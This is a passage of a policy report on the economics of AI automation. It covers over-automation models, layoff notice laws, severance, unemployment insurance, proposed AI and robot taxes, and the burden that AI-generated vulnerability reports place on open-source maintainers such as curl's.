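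AI may also become easier to integrate, which lowers k. As k falls from $100 to $63, the gap between the automation rate competing firms choose and the rate that is jointly best for them widens from 28 points to 44. Below $63 competing firms already automate everything, while the jointly best rate keeps rising, so the gap narrows. It closes at $35, where the jointly best rate also reaches 100 per cent, and below that competing firms and a monopolist automate equally. Competing firms therefore lose profit by over-automating only while AI is good enough to tempt them and still costly enough to install that they would jointly do better to stop partway.

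### Why most remedies leave the gap open

A universal basic income gives everyone the same payment, so it raises every firm's revenue by the same amount whether or not the firm automates. It doesn't change what a firm gains from automating further, so the firm's automation rate stays at 63 per cent. Higher revenue might even attract new firms, which would widen the gap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas apply this conclusion only to unconditional payments from general revenue, which they say would still protect living standards. The basic-income advocate Scott Santens disputes their treatment of basic income but supports the tax. His *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All* (2026) proposes letting firms avoid the tax by offering a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or payments to displaced workers. The four-day week and the payments would keep up workers' spending, which is what matters in the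 model. Lower prices would do little, since firms in the model already cut prices when sales fall.

A tax on profits does not change how much firms automate, because it takes the same fraction of the gain at every rate of automation and so leaves the most profitable rate the same.

Retraining narrows the gap because it raises the share of lost income that workers recover. If that share rose from 30 to 60 per cent, the demand lost per task would fall to $20. Firms would automate 66 per cent of tasks, slightly more than before, but the jointly best rate would be 50 per cent, so the gap would fall to 16 points. The gap closes only when workers recover all of their lost income.

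If workers own shares in the firm, they spend some of its profit in the sector. Even if workers received all the profits, they would spend only half of that money there, and firms would still automate about 58 per cent of tasks. No firm would start such a scheme to raise its own sales, because each dollar it gave workers would bring back only 10 cents.

Agreements between firms fail for a different reason. If four of the five firms promised to act in their joint interest, they would automate 42 per cent of their work, while the fifth would stay at 63 per cent and benefit from the customers the others had preserved. Each of the four would also gain by cheating, and none could easily see how much work a rival had automated.

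A corrective tax of $28 per automated task charges each firm for the sales its rivals lose as a result. Automating a task then brings in $35 ($70 minus the $28 tax and the firm's own $7 of lost sales), and firms stop automating at 35 per cent.

However, whether owners also gain depends on who receives the tax revenue. At 35 per cent, each firm pays $9.80 in tax per position, which is more than the $6.10 it gains from automating. Firms do better than they would with no tax only if the state returns the revenue to them in equal shares, and then displaced workers receive none of it. If the workers got the money and spent half of it in the sector, firms would be about $1.20 per position better off than with no automation, against $2.20 with no tax, so owners would have good reason to oppose that version.

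Severance pay also comes closer to matching the tax than the paper suggests. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that paying each displaced worker narrows the gap between the automation rate competing firms choose and the rate they would choose jointly, but cannot close it unless the payment replaces all the lost income. The joint rate they use is the one firms would choose while paying severance, and severance lowers that rate too. By the model's formulas, a compulsory payment of about $31 per displaced worker would also bring firms' automation rate down to 35 per cent.

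### Whether the lost sales are a real loss

In the basic model, a task yields the same output whether a person or AI does it. The five firms therefore produce as much as before, and when spending falls by $35, the price drops until everything sells. Other buyers get the goods that the laid-off worker can no longer afford, at a lower price. Buyers gain what the firms lose, so this part of the damage is a pecuniary externality. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count the firms' loss but not the buyers' gain, and they concede, when discussing more productive AI, that measuring in money understates what consumers get.

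This objection does not excuse the firms, because the example also contains real waste. Suppose the $30 the worker recovers is pay for other work. The economy has then spent $30 on AI to free $30 worth of the worker's time, so no gain offsets the integration costs. Those come to about $20 per task position by the time firms reach 63 per cent. This is the waste of idle labour that the six-month ledger showed, and the worker bears most of the loss. A tax set by rivals' lost sales would be too low here, though it would correctly fall to zero once workers found jobs at their old pay.

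Rivals' losses become a real cost to the economy if prices and wages are slow to adjust. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, study a whole economy in which wages are sticky, workers spend all they earn and rich owners save more as they get richer. Automation shifts income from workers to owners, and if policymakers don't respond, sales, investment and employment fall even though firms have become more productive.

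In Fornaro and Wolf's model, however, the central bank can turn the slump into a boom, led at first by investment in the new technology, if it keeps interest rates low enough for full employment. It faces two obstacles. Automation lowers the demand for labour, so full employment requires lower real wages, which means higher prices if money wages don't fall. Later, weak spending by workers may require interest rates below zero, which the bank cannot set. Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest subsidies for employment or lower taxes on labour, and they stress that they are not predicting a slump. As long as monetary policy works, the demand argument for an automation tax is much weaker, and any case for the tax has to rest on what happens to the workers.

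### How much rests on the assumptions

The size of the gap depends most on how much income displaced workers recover. The 30 per cent recovery in the example is one of the paper's illustrative values, and it is low. The long-serving Pennsylvania workers in the last section lost about a quarter of their earnings, which would put recovery near 75 per cent. The demand lost per task would then be $12.50, and firms would automate 67.5 per cent of tasks, though 57.5 per cent would be best for them jointly. The excess would cost them about 50 cents per position out of a possible gain of $16.50. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy for automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas allow for this, but think past experience makes it unlikely.

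The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. If they spent half, firms would automate about 58 per cent of tasks, so the gap would narrow by about five percentage points.

Wages are also fixed in the basic version. If layoffs drove the wage down from $100 to $80, replacing a worker would save less, and firms would automate 44 per cent of tasks when 22 per cent would be best for them jointly. The gap would be smaller than with fixed wages, but the people who kept their jobs would earn a fifth less. If wages fell close to the cost of AI, the gap would vanish, an outcome Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call Pyrrhic.

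The paper treats its single-sector model as a cautious choice, since laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. In the example, firms in other sectors lose another $35 of sales per task. But automation also adds to spending elsewhere, because owners spend some of their profits on other things and customers who pay less for one product have more left for others. A one-sector model omits both the lost sales and the added spending, so it could err in either direction.

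Finally, in the basic model, the sector never sells more when prices fall. Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, points out that when automation makes something cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that the industry needs more workers than before. The effect depends on the product. People may want far more software if it gets cheap, but are unlikely to want many more tax returns.

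Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas have softened their wording slightly. In March 2026 they wrote that only an automation tax could remove the excess automation. In the version of their abstract that Ganz quoted in August, they dropped "only" and described the model as one of an economy in transition, but they still held that none of the other remedies could remove the excess.

### A trap with a way out

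Banerjee and Wang's *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) accepts that layoffs reduce other firms' sales but reaches a different conclusion about policy. The firms in their model are local service businesses, such as law offices and design studios, that all use AI already. Each chooses whether to keep a full team working with AI or let AI replace much of the team. A full team is a fixed cost but earns a higher margin, while an automated firm has a small payroll and pays the AI supplier for each job.

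Suppose a firm with a team keeps 80 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for AI and has a payroll of $50, while an automated firm keeps 60 cents and has a payroll of $20. If every firm keeps its team, the wages workers spend locally keep sales at $160 per firm. Each firm then earns $78, and a firm that automated alone would earn $76, so none automates. If every firm automates, payroll falls by $30 per firm and local spending by $20, which reduces sales to $140 per firm. Each firm then earns $64, and a firm that alone rebuilt its team would earn $62, so none rebuilds. Both situations are stable, but every firm earns $14 more when all keep their teams.

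In *The AI Layoff Trap*, each firm gains by automating whatever its competitors do, so the tax has to last as long as that incentive does. In Banerjee and Wang's model, a temporary policy is enough. Automated firms would pay firms that keep their teams, much as carmakers that sell too few electric cars in California buy credits from those that sell more. The payments would cost the public nothing and would end once the teams were back. Sometimes too few teams remain for rebuilding to be worth its cost, and the best policy is then to do nothing.

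The two theories also differ on the effects of local ownership. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, the gap narrows when local owners spend their profits nearby. In Banerjee and Wang's, more local ownership can widen the range of conditions in which a region gets stuck, because the fees to the AI supplier leave the region no matter who owns the firms.

### Other reasons firms may automate too much

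The demand argument depends on competition between firms. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion without it, by considering displaced workers who cannot borrow. Automation costs money now and pays off later. Firms weigh the two using the interest rate their investors accept, but a worker who has just lost an income and cannot get a loan values money now far more. Slower automation leaves more to consume in the early years, when these workers are poorest.

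Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to American data, including wages by occupation since 1980. The best tax on automation starts at about 5 per cent, rises to 7 per cent over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years instead of 15 to reach its halfway point. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 per cent more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 per cent and new generations 0.08 per cent, for an overall gain of 0.20 per cent. Giving displaced workers the same benefit through wage supplements would cost about $20,000 per worker. These effects are modest, and they come from a model in which automation spreads over decades. Faster displacement could worsen the hardship of the early years.

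In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), the economists João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles also find that the best robot tax is temporary. According to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, it falls to zero as displaced workers retire and new ones choose occupations knowing what machines can do. Guerreiro and his colleagues assume that workers and machines end up where they are most productive, and they tax robots to reduce inequality, accepting some loss of output. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, slowing automation also improves efficiency, so even a government that cares nothing about equality would want to slow it.

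Tax law offers a simpler explanation for too much automation. According to MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026), the effective American tax rate is 25.5 per cent on labour and 5 per cent on software and equipment. As with the payroll tax in the last section, part of what a firm saves by automating is lost public revenue. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, whose 2020 work the centre summarises, argue that the gap in tax rates has led companies to automate jobs that machines do little or no better than people. Bringing the two rates closer together would remedy this without requiring anyone to estimate a rival's lost sales.

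Firms may also put each other at risk politically. In the model in *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026), each firm's automation raises capital's share of income and with it the chance of a successful revolt, which no single firm takes into account. A state that served only the owners of capital would therefore want to limit automation to protect them. It could also redistribute income or repress dissent, and in the model it usually chooses repression, which allows more automation. As in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, firms together damage something they all depend on, but here the remedy the owners prefer can leave workers worse off.

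None of these replies tests the demand argument on company data. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mounting layoffs in industries such as customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. They accept that displacement has not reached the necessary scale, which is consistent with the employment figures in the last section. Falling profits would also be weak evidence, since a price war lowers profits even when workers spend as much as before. A better test would compare firms in regions where demand for local services rises for reasons unrelated to AI with firms elsewhere. If automating is profitable whatever the state of the market, as in *The AI Layoff Trap*, both groups should replace as many people. If Banerjee and Wang are right, more firms in the regions with rising demand should keep their teams.

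## Keeping the cost of layoffs with employers: notice, contributions, taxes and public funds

In the ledger for one office worker, the employer recovered its severance payment within three months, while the worker and the public had still not recovered their losses. American employers already pay part of the cost of layoffs through notice periods and insurance contributions. Since 2025, legislators, unions and AI companies have proposed ways to make employers, or the AI industry as a whole, pay more. Some proposals would charge the firm that lays people off, while others would raise money for displaced workers without affecting the decision to automate.

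### Notice

The US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with at least 100 full-time staff to give 60 days' written notice of a plant closure or mass layoff. A layoff counts as "mass" if a site loses at least 500 people, or at least 50 people who make up at least a third of its staff. An employer that gives no notice owes up to 60 days' pay and benefits.

For the worker on $60,000, 60 days' notice is worth just under $10,000 in wages and a chance to look for a job while still employed. It costs the firm less, because the firm still gets the work. The firm loses only 60 days of savings from replacing the worker with software, about $4,000 if the software costs $40,000 a year.

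California's version applies to sites with 75 or more employees and covers any layoff of 50 or more people there within 30 days. A firm that dismissed 49 people at a site every five weeks would never have to give notice under it. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951, which takes effect in January 2027 and adds disclosure requirements when AI or other automated technology causes a layoff "in whole or in substantial part". The employer must title the notice as one for technology displacement and list the jobs lost, the functions it will automate and the type of system, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026).

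The bill was originally much stronger. Its first version, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), would have required 90 days' notice whenever automation displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was fewer. Earlier versions would also have given those workers first claim on other jobs at the firm and required employers to report when they stopped hiring for a position because of AI. Legislators removed all of this before the final vote. The thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties did not change, as Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), a briefing from an employment-law firm, notes.

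Instead of a hiring notice, the final law requires the state's employment department to report to the legislature on AI and hiring by January 2028. The report may recommend a hiring notice, but a summary of existing research would also satisfy the law. Employers therefore don't have to give notice when they hire less because of AI, although the Stanford payroll data suggest that this is the main way firms adjust to it.

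Disclosure also depends on employers' candour. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that New York began asking in 2025 whether AI had contributed to a layoff, and that no notice in the following year cited it. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts announced nationwide from January to November 2026 that employers blamed on AI, or 21 per cent of all cuts. New York has about 6 per cent of American jobs, so its proportionate share would be roughly 8,500. Many of those cuts would be too small or too scattered to need a notice, but that is unlikely to explain why no notice cited AI. A company that blames AI to please investors has no such reason to mention it on a state form. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that until the state clarifies what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going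 to be a checkbox". Connecticut has required a similar disclosure since October 2026.

### Severance and union contracts

New Jersey has required severance pay in mass layoffs since 2023, at one week's wages for each year of service. The worker earning $60,000 would get about $11,500 with ten years' service, instead of the $5,000 in the ledger. That would cut the worker's six-month loss from about $11,000 to $4,500 and the firm's gain from $7,300 to less than $800.

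A firm that must pay to dismiss people has a reason to hire fewer of them. The economist Edward Lazear estimated in 1990, from data on developed countries, that requiring three months' severance for workers with ten years' service would reduce the share of the population in work by about 1 per cent. If that is right, many of the people left without work would be young applicants. Lazear also noted that employers and workers could undo the rule by agreeing on lower wages in advance, so that workers would pay for their own severance.

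Unions have won protections beyond what the law requires. The hotel and casino workers' union in Las Vegas negotiated contracts in 2023 that give members $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminates their job. That same year, Hollywood writers won a rule that studios cannot treat AI output as a writer's work, so they cannot use a machine-written draft to reduce a writer's credit or pay.

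The clearest case of a union selling its consent to automation dates from 1960, when shipping employers on the American west coast agreed to pay about $29 million into a fund for dockers' early retirement and guaranteed earnings. In return, the union let them mechanise the ports. This was close to the bargain Coase described, and it worked because one union could speak for nearly everyone whose jobs were at risk. It did nothing for people who might have become dockers later. Today only about 6 per cent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union.

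### Why experience rating charges only part of the cost

The unemployment tax on American employers rises with their past layoffs, under a method called experience rating. Most states keep an account for each employer, add the taxes it pays, subtract the benefits its former staff draw, and set its tax rate by the balance relative to its payroll. This is in principle the most direct charge on layoffs in American law, but ceilings on the rate and on taxable wages keep it small.

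Suppose a California firm with 100 employees replaces 40 of them with software, and each draws $450 a week in unemployment benefits for 26 weeks. The benefits come to $468,000. California's unemployment insurance tax applies only to the first $7,000 of each worker's annual wages, at no more than 6.2 per cent, so the firm pays at most $434 a year for each remaining employee, or about $26,000 for all 60. Even if all of that went towards the benefits, repaying them would take about 18 years. If the firm is already at the top rate, further layoffs do not raise its tax.

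Other employers cover the shortfall. California's fund also borrowed from the federal government during the pandemic, and every employer in the state pays the extra federal tax that repays the loan at the same rate, whatever its layoff record. Automation makes the problem worse because the tax is charged on payroll, which shrinks when a firm automates.

The economist Robert Topel estimated in the 1980s that incomplete experience rating accounted for roughly 30 per cent of unemployment from temporary layoffs, because firms could send workers home in a slack month while others paid most of their benefits. Nobody has shown a comparable effect when software permanently replaces workers, but the subsidy works in the same way.

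States could close much of the gap by taxing more of each wage, as Washington State does, and by raising the top rate. Charities and public bodies can already choose to repay the state for benefits dollar for dollar instead of paying the tax. Requiring this of every employer would charge each one the full cost of its former workers' benefits, but it would also remove the insurance, so a small firm that lost its main customer would owe the most when its income had fallen. Higher charges also give employers more reason to contest former workers' claims. Even full repayment would return only the $11,700 in benefits, while studies of mass layoffs imply that a worker on $60,000 loses $84,000 in earnings.

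### Reporting AI's effects on jobs

Legislators who want to charge employers for AI layoffs first need to know how many there are. In July 2026 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded in its analysis of *SB 951* (2026) that policymakers lacked reliable data on when, where and how automation contributes to layoffs and hiring freezes.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, introduced in November 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, would collect such data nationally. Listed companies and federal agencies would report to the Secretary of Labor within 30 days of the end of each quarter, and the government could extend the requirement to some private companies by regulation, according to Workplace Privacy Report (2025). They would report how many people they laid off and hired because of AI, and how many positions they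 left unfilled because of it, which the state notices omit. Neither this bill nor a House version introduced in June 2026 has passed. PolicySoup's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* shows the Senate bill still in committee, and both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

State disclosure rules may not last either. A draft by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but it has not become law.

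Even with better counts, companies would still decide whether AI was a substantial cause of a layoff. The counts would also miss people whose jobs change without disappearing, which experts in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) thought might be the bigger effect. If Congress later taxed the layoffs that companies report, companies would have a strong reason to report fewer of them, so the same form could not easily be used both to count layoffs and to tax them.

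### Three ways to tax the switch to software

Gonzalez (2022) explains in *They Took Our Jobs* that an employer that automates avoids payroll tax and can also treat its machines as capital investment, which the law taxes more lightly than labor. The capital advantage mostly disappears when a firm subscribes to an AI service, because it deducts the fee from its profits just as it deducts a wage. The firm still saves the payroll tax, which comes to $9,180 a year on a $60,000 wage.

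Faivre and Cen regard a payroll tax on AI as the most natural replacement in principle. But nobody pays software a wage, so there is no obvious amount to tax. The alternatives are to tax the jobs or tasks a firm automates, the AI it buys, or its profits.

Consider three firms that each spend $400,000 a year on AI. One has replaced ten workers on $60,000 with it. Another has kept its ten workers and uses AI to help them. A third is a start-up that has never employed anyone to do the work. The two older firms each make $400,000 in profit and the start-up breaks even. The payroll tax lost on ten jobs is about $92,000 a year, and the rates below would each raise that amount from the firm that replaced its staff:

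| Tax | Replaced ten workers | Kept ten workers | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9,200 per automated job | $92,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 23% of spending on AI | $92,000 | $92,000 | $92,000 |
| 23% extra on profits | $92,000 | $92,000 | 0 |

Only the tax on automated jobs distinguishes firms that replaced their workers from firms that kept them. It comes closest to the task tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour, and it is the hardest to collect. Tax inspectors can count layoffs but can't observe the reasons for them, and New York's empty notices suggest that firms wouldn't admit to automation. A firm could also avoid the tax by letting staff leave and automating a few months later, or by passing the work to a contractor that had never employed people to do it.

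Who pays such a tax depends on competition. If every rival has automated and owes the tax, prices rise and customers pay most of it. If rivals include untaxed start-ups, the older firm can't raise its prices, and its owners pay. The tax would also discourage hiring, because firms would risk owing it for each new employee whom software might later replace.

A tax on AI use is easier to measure. Developers already meter business customers' use in tokens, short chunks of text that a model reads or writes, and could add the tax to the bill. A flat charge per token would raise the prices of cheap models by a larger percentage. At $1 per million tokens, it would double the price of a model that costs $1 per million and add 4 per cent to the price of one that costs $25. A tax set as a percentage of the bill would avoid this.

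Customers would bear much of this tax, particularly if they had no good substitute. Large customers could avoid it by running models on their own machines. Faivre and Cen suggest either a companion tax on data centres or a rate low enough that building an in-house system isn't worthwhile. Moving the servers abroad would be a less effective way to avoid the tax, because governments outside the United States already collect tax on digital services at the point of sale. On its own, the tax would leave most of the computing used to train models untaxed.

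The main fault of a software tax is that it charges a firm that kept its workers as much as a firm that replaced them. The right rate is also hard to find. If a firm spends $40,000 on software per worker replaced, a 23 per cent tax covers the lost payroll tax while the worker is unemployed. Once the worker earns $45,000 elsewhere, the public loses only $2,295 a year, and a rate of about 6 per cent would cover the loss. If the price of the software halves, both rates have to double to raise the same amount.

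Governments can easily tax profits, since they already do, but it is hard to say which profits come from AI. Faivre and Cen discuss taxing only profits above some normal level, or requiring companies to put their AI business in a separate subsidiary. Firms could relabel AI income or move patents and reported profits to low-tax countries. Owners probably bear most of a profits tax, though economists disagree about how much of it reaches workers and customers. The tax would also reduce the return on investments unrelated to AI. A profits tax can pay for retraining, but it gives firms no reason to keep workers because it doesn't change which rate of automation is most profitable.

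Any tax aimed at AI also needs a definition of AI. Faivre and Cen ask whether a firm that adapts someone else's model counts as a developer, and they expect firms to redesign products to fall just outside the legal definition. One of their suggestions is to tax companies that market their products as AI. This would discourage exaggerated claims about AI, but a firm could drop the label if its customers do not care about it.

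Taxes have a political advantage in the United States because the Senate can pass them by simple majority under the budget rules, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But Faivre and Cen also warn that AI companies are better organised than the workers such a tax would help, and may win exemptions that defeat its purpose.

### What happened when South Korea cut its subsidy for robots

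In 2018, South Korea reduced a tax credit for companies that invested in automation, which made robots more expensive much as a small tax would. The credit fell by two percentage points for medium-sized and large firms, while small firms kept the full credit (Braun 2026, *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*).

Holtmann, Braun and colleagues compared industries and firms affected by the cut with unaffected ones, before and after 2018. Investment in automation fell sharply in the affected industries, and affected firms increased employment. Firms short of cash reduced their total investment, while firms with enough cash moved money from robots to more productive uses. Braun concludes that the old credit had led firms to invest too much in automation.

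The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2026), a think tank that opposes robot taxes, reports that Korean industries installed 28 per cent fewer robots relative to their Japanese counterparts. It says the average effect on employment was statistically insignificant and that only firms with enough cash shifted towards hiring. If so, Korea gave up a good deal of automation for few extra jobs.

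The size of the fall is a reason for caution, because losing two points of credit raises the cost of a robot by only about 2 per cent, yet installations dropped by 28 per cent. Some firms may have bought early to beat the deadline, and a slump in memory chips in 2019 hurt Korea's electronics makers, who are big buyers of robots. ITIF gives a bigger cut in the credit for large firms, from 7 to 3 per cent, but even that is small next to the drop. The evidence also concerns factory machines, and a company can put off buying a robot arm more easily than it can go without a chatbot subscription that its competitors already have.

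The result supports ending subsidies for automation more strongly than it supports taxing automation. Opponents want larger subsidies. An opinion article in The Korea Times (2025) urged the government to restore the credit to 10 per cent for ordinary firms and spend the resulting tax revenue on retraining.

### Funds that pay people without charging the employer

Several American proposals would collect money from the AI industry rather than restrict employers' layoff decisions. According to Faivre and Cen, Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to start a publicly owned investment fund. Existing shareholders would own a smaller share of each company, but the companies would not need cash to pay the tax.

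Who receives the money from such a fund matters as much as the size of the tax. As a rough calculation, suppose AI companies worth $5 trillion in total gave the fund a tenth of their shares, and it paid out 4 per cent a year, or $20 billion. Shared among all Americans, that would be about $60 each. If it went only to displaced workers with losses of $84,000 each, it would fully compensate about 240,000 people a year, more than the 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI that Goldman counted over three and a half years.

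Economists like one-time taxes because a tax that companies believe won't be repeated cannot change what they do afterwards. If investors suspect that Congress will repeat the tax, they will put less money into AI companies. The tax would also fall on AI developers rather than on the firms that laid people off.

Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced in September 2026, would tax the AI industry to create an AI Horizon Fund. The fund would pay for job training, paid work that leads to a credential and a stronger safety net, according to endorsements in the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reported in October that a bill from Senator Ron Wyden would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if joblessness jumped. The worker in the ledger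 could then draw up to $23,400. Neither bill has become law.

Leaders of the two best-known AI developers have also proposed sharing the gains. In a 2025 interview with Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that about 3 per cent of the revenue from each use of a model might go to the government for redistribution. On $40,000 of software a year, that would raise $1,200, roughly an eighth of the payroll tax lost with a $60,000 job. The proposal would raise substantial revenue only if AI revenue became very large, which is the scenario Amodei had in mind.

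Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, proposed an American Equity Fund in 2021, and a recent OpenAI policy paper revived it, according to Faivre and Cen. In the 2021 version, companies above a certain size would transfer shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value to the fund every year, and landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of the value of their land. Every adult would receive an annual payment, which Altman thought could reach $13,500 within a decade. That figure depended on taxing all large companies and all private land, so most of the money would come from owners who build no AI. Like a basic income, the payment would not slow layoffs.

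### The economists' case against robot taxes

Many economists who favour helping displaced workers still oppose taxing the machines. They start from a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. If a government can tax incomes and purchases freely, it should leave the tools of production untaxed, because taxing them reduces the economy's output. It can do better by letting firms use the cheapest method and then taxing the people who gain.

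Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026) reach a similar answer in a model of the American economy in which automation raises productivity and displaces unskilled workers. They looked for the rates of four taxes that would make society best off in the long run. When automation becomes more productive, the best tax rates on robots and on income from capital are both zero, because the harm from lost investment outweighs the benefit of sharing income more equally.

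Sergio Rebelo, who co-wrote *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, expected the same result but did not find it. In practice, an income tax cannot charge people different rates according to whether their work is routine. A tax on robots makes them more expensive, which raises the wages of the routine workers they compete with and so shifts income to those workers from everyone else, as Kellogg Insight's *How a “Robot Tax” Could Reduce Income Inequality* explains.

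The two results conflict less than they seem to. Nakatani and Miyamoto compare economies that have finished adjusting, while the robot taxes that Rebelo's group and Beraja and Zorzi favour are temporary. A zero rate in the long run is therefore consistent with a positive rate for the next decade or two. The harder objection is that if a country acted alone, its firms would face higher costs than foreign rivals, and some of the work would move abroad along with the jobs the tax was meant to save.

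The payroll-tax gap is a separate matter because closing it would remove a distortion that the government created. Congress could close it by cutting the tax on wages, without having to define AI. But that tax pays for Social Security and Medicare, so Congress would have to replace the money, most likely with a higher tax on profits or consumption.

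## Degraded feedback systems: the cost of checking what AI produces

The workers in the last three sections mostly had some connection with the firm that replaced them. AI also takes up the time of people who have never dealt with the firm that built it or with whoever used it. Many of them maintain feedback systems, through which people notice errors and report them to someone who can correct them, or users replenish a shared source of knowledge. Bug reports and scientific peer review are meant to catch errors, while Wikipedia depends on some of its readers becoming editors.

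AI damages these systems by flooding them or by starving them. Flooding happens when producing a submission takes almost no effort but checking it takes as much as before. Starvation happens when people get answers from an AI and stop visiting or contributing to the source it learned from.

### What a flood does to the cost of a real finding

Suppose a software project receives 20 reports of possible security flaws a week, of which 5 are real, and each report takes an hour to check. The project spends 20 hours a week checking, or 4 hours per real flaw. AI then makes reports easier to write, and the project gets 100 a week, of which 6 are real. Checking them takes 100 hours, or almost 17 per real flaw, and the extra 80 hours turn up one more flaw.

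If an hour of checking costs $100, the weekly bill rises from $2,000 to $10,000, and the senders pay none of it. Suppose the project pays a $500 bounty for each real flaw, and a report costs the sender $1 to generate. A report with a 1-in-80 chance of being right earns the sender $6.25 on average, so sending it is profitable, even though the project spends $100 checking a report that is probably wrong.

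If the project has only 40 of the 100 hours it needs and cannot tell in advance which reports are good, it will find on average 2.4 of the 6 real flaws, fewer than half of what it found before the flood. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) uses a formal model to reach a similar conclusion about scientific journals. In the model, once papers become easy enough to produce, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and can fall, even if editors direct their reviewers' attention as well as possible. The loss is larger if reviewers give up.

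### Security reports to open-source projects

The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions and has perhaps 30 billion installations. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), by the project's founder, reports that three or four vulnerability reports arrived each week at that time. Seven experienced maintainers assessed them, which took anything from hours to several days. A growing number of the reports were made up. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one that described a crash in a function that did not exist. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

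The false reports then largely disappeared, but the total kept rising. By April curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, and 15 to 16 per cent of them were confirmed vulnerabilities, as high a share as before AI, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. According to Stenberg's weekly log, curl received about ten reports a day for several days running in late October. All of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months involved AI, and Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) describes them as typically accurate, "even if much too wordy".

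So the example of 100 reports with 6 real ones fits curl in 2025 better than curl today. Most reports now point to something that needs fixing. One release in October 2026 fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of them serious enough for the team to bring the release forward, as Stenberg explained in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. These fixes benefit billions of users, but only a handful of people do the work. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg wrote that he was spending almost all his days on security reports, and asked companies that build on curl to pay for more developers.

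Anthropic's scanning service for open-source code provides a rare count of what AI finds when nobody is seeking a reward. It sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed 5, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and 3 as not bugs, and found 1 completely wrong. Following the advice in that one would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The team therefore checked nine reports for each confirmed vulnerability, or 1.1 for each genuine fault of any kind. The maintainers had asked for the scan, so on the definitions in this report Anthropic shifted no cost onto them, but Stenberg says they may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

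Google's experience was worse. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its reward programme for open-source software, because the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid (Markovic 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google paid for reports, while curl no longer did. That would explain why curl stopped receiving junk reports, but AI models also improved in the same months. HackerOne, the platform curl uses, saw better AI-assisted submissions even from people still working for rewards, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

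According to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, Stenberg mostly blames the people who send bad reports, since AI only makes reports easy to submit. He has a good case under Calabresi's test, which puts the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Someone who uses AI to find a suspected flaw can have the same AI try to reproduce it for very little money, while the model's maker doesn't know who will send its output where. But the senders are hard to reach. LWN reports that curl asked reporters to declare their use of AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day.

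Asking reporters for money up front avoids the need to identify them. Bram Cohen, who created BitTorrent, proposes in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* that each reporter put down about $100. In the example above, a sender who stands to win $500 and lose $100 will send a report only if it has at least a one-in-six chance of being right, which would stop nearly all of the 80 extra reports. But that threshold is slightly above the share of curl's reports that were real vulnerabilities in the spring, so it would also deter many people who find ordinary bugs. Cohen would refund deposits for honest mistakes, but judging honesty also takes time. He also concedes that swindlers could set up fake bounties to collect the deposits.

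The foundation behind the cryptocurrency Ethereum already charges a small non-refundable fee to submit a bug report and requires a working demonstration of the flaw. The demonstration probably matters more than the money, because it makes the sender do part of the checking. But a commenter on Cohen's proposal, who had watched judges sort through hundreds of reports, warned that AI-written demonstrations can be as tiring to check as the reports themselves. A fee also makes little sense for a project like curl, which pays no bounty and would be charging strangers for helping it.

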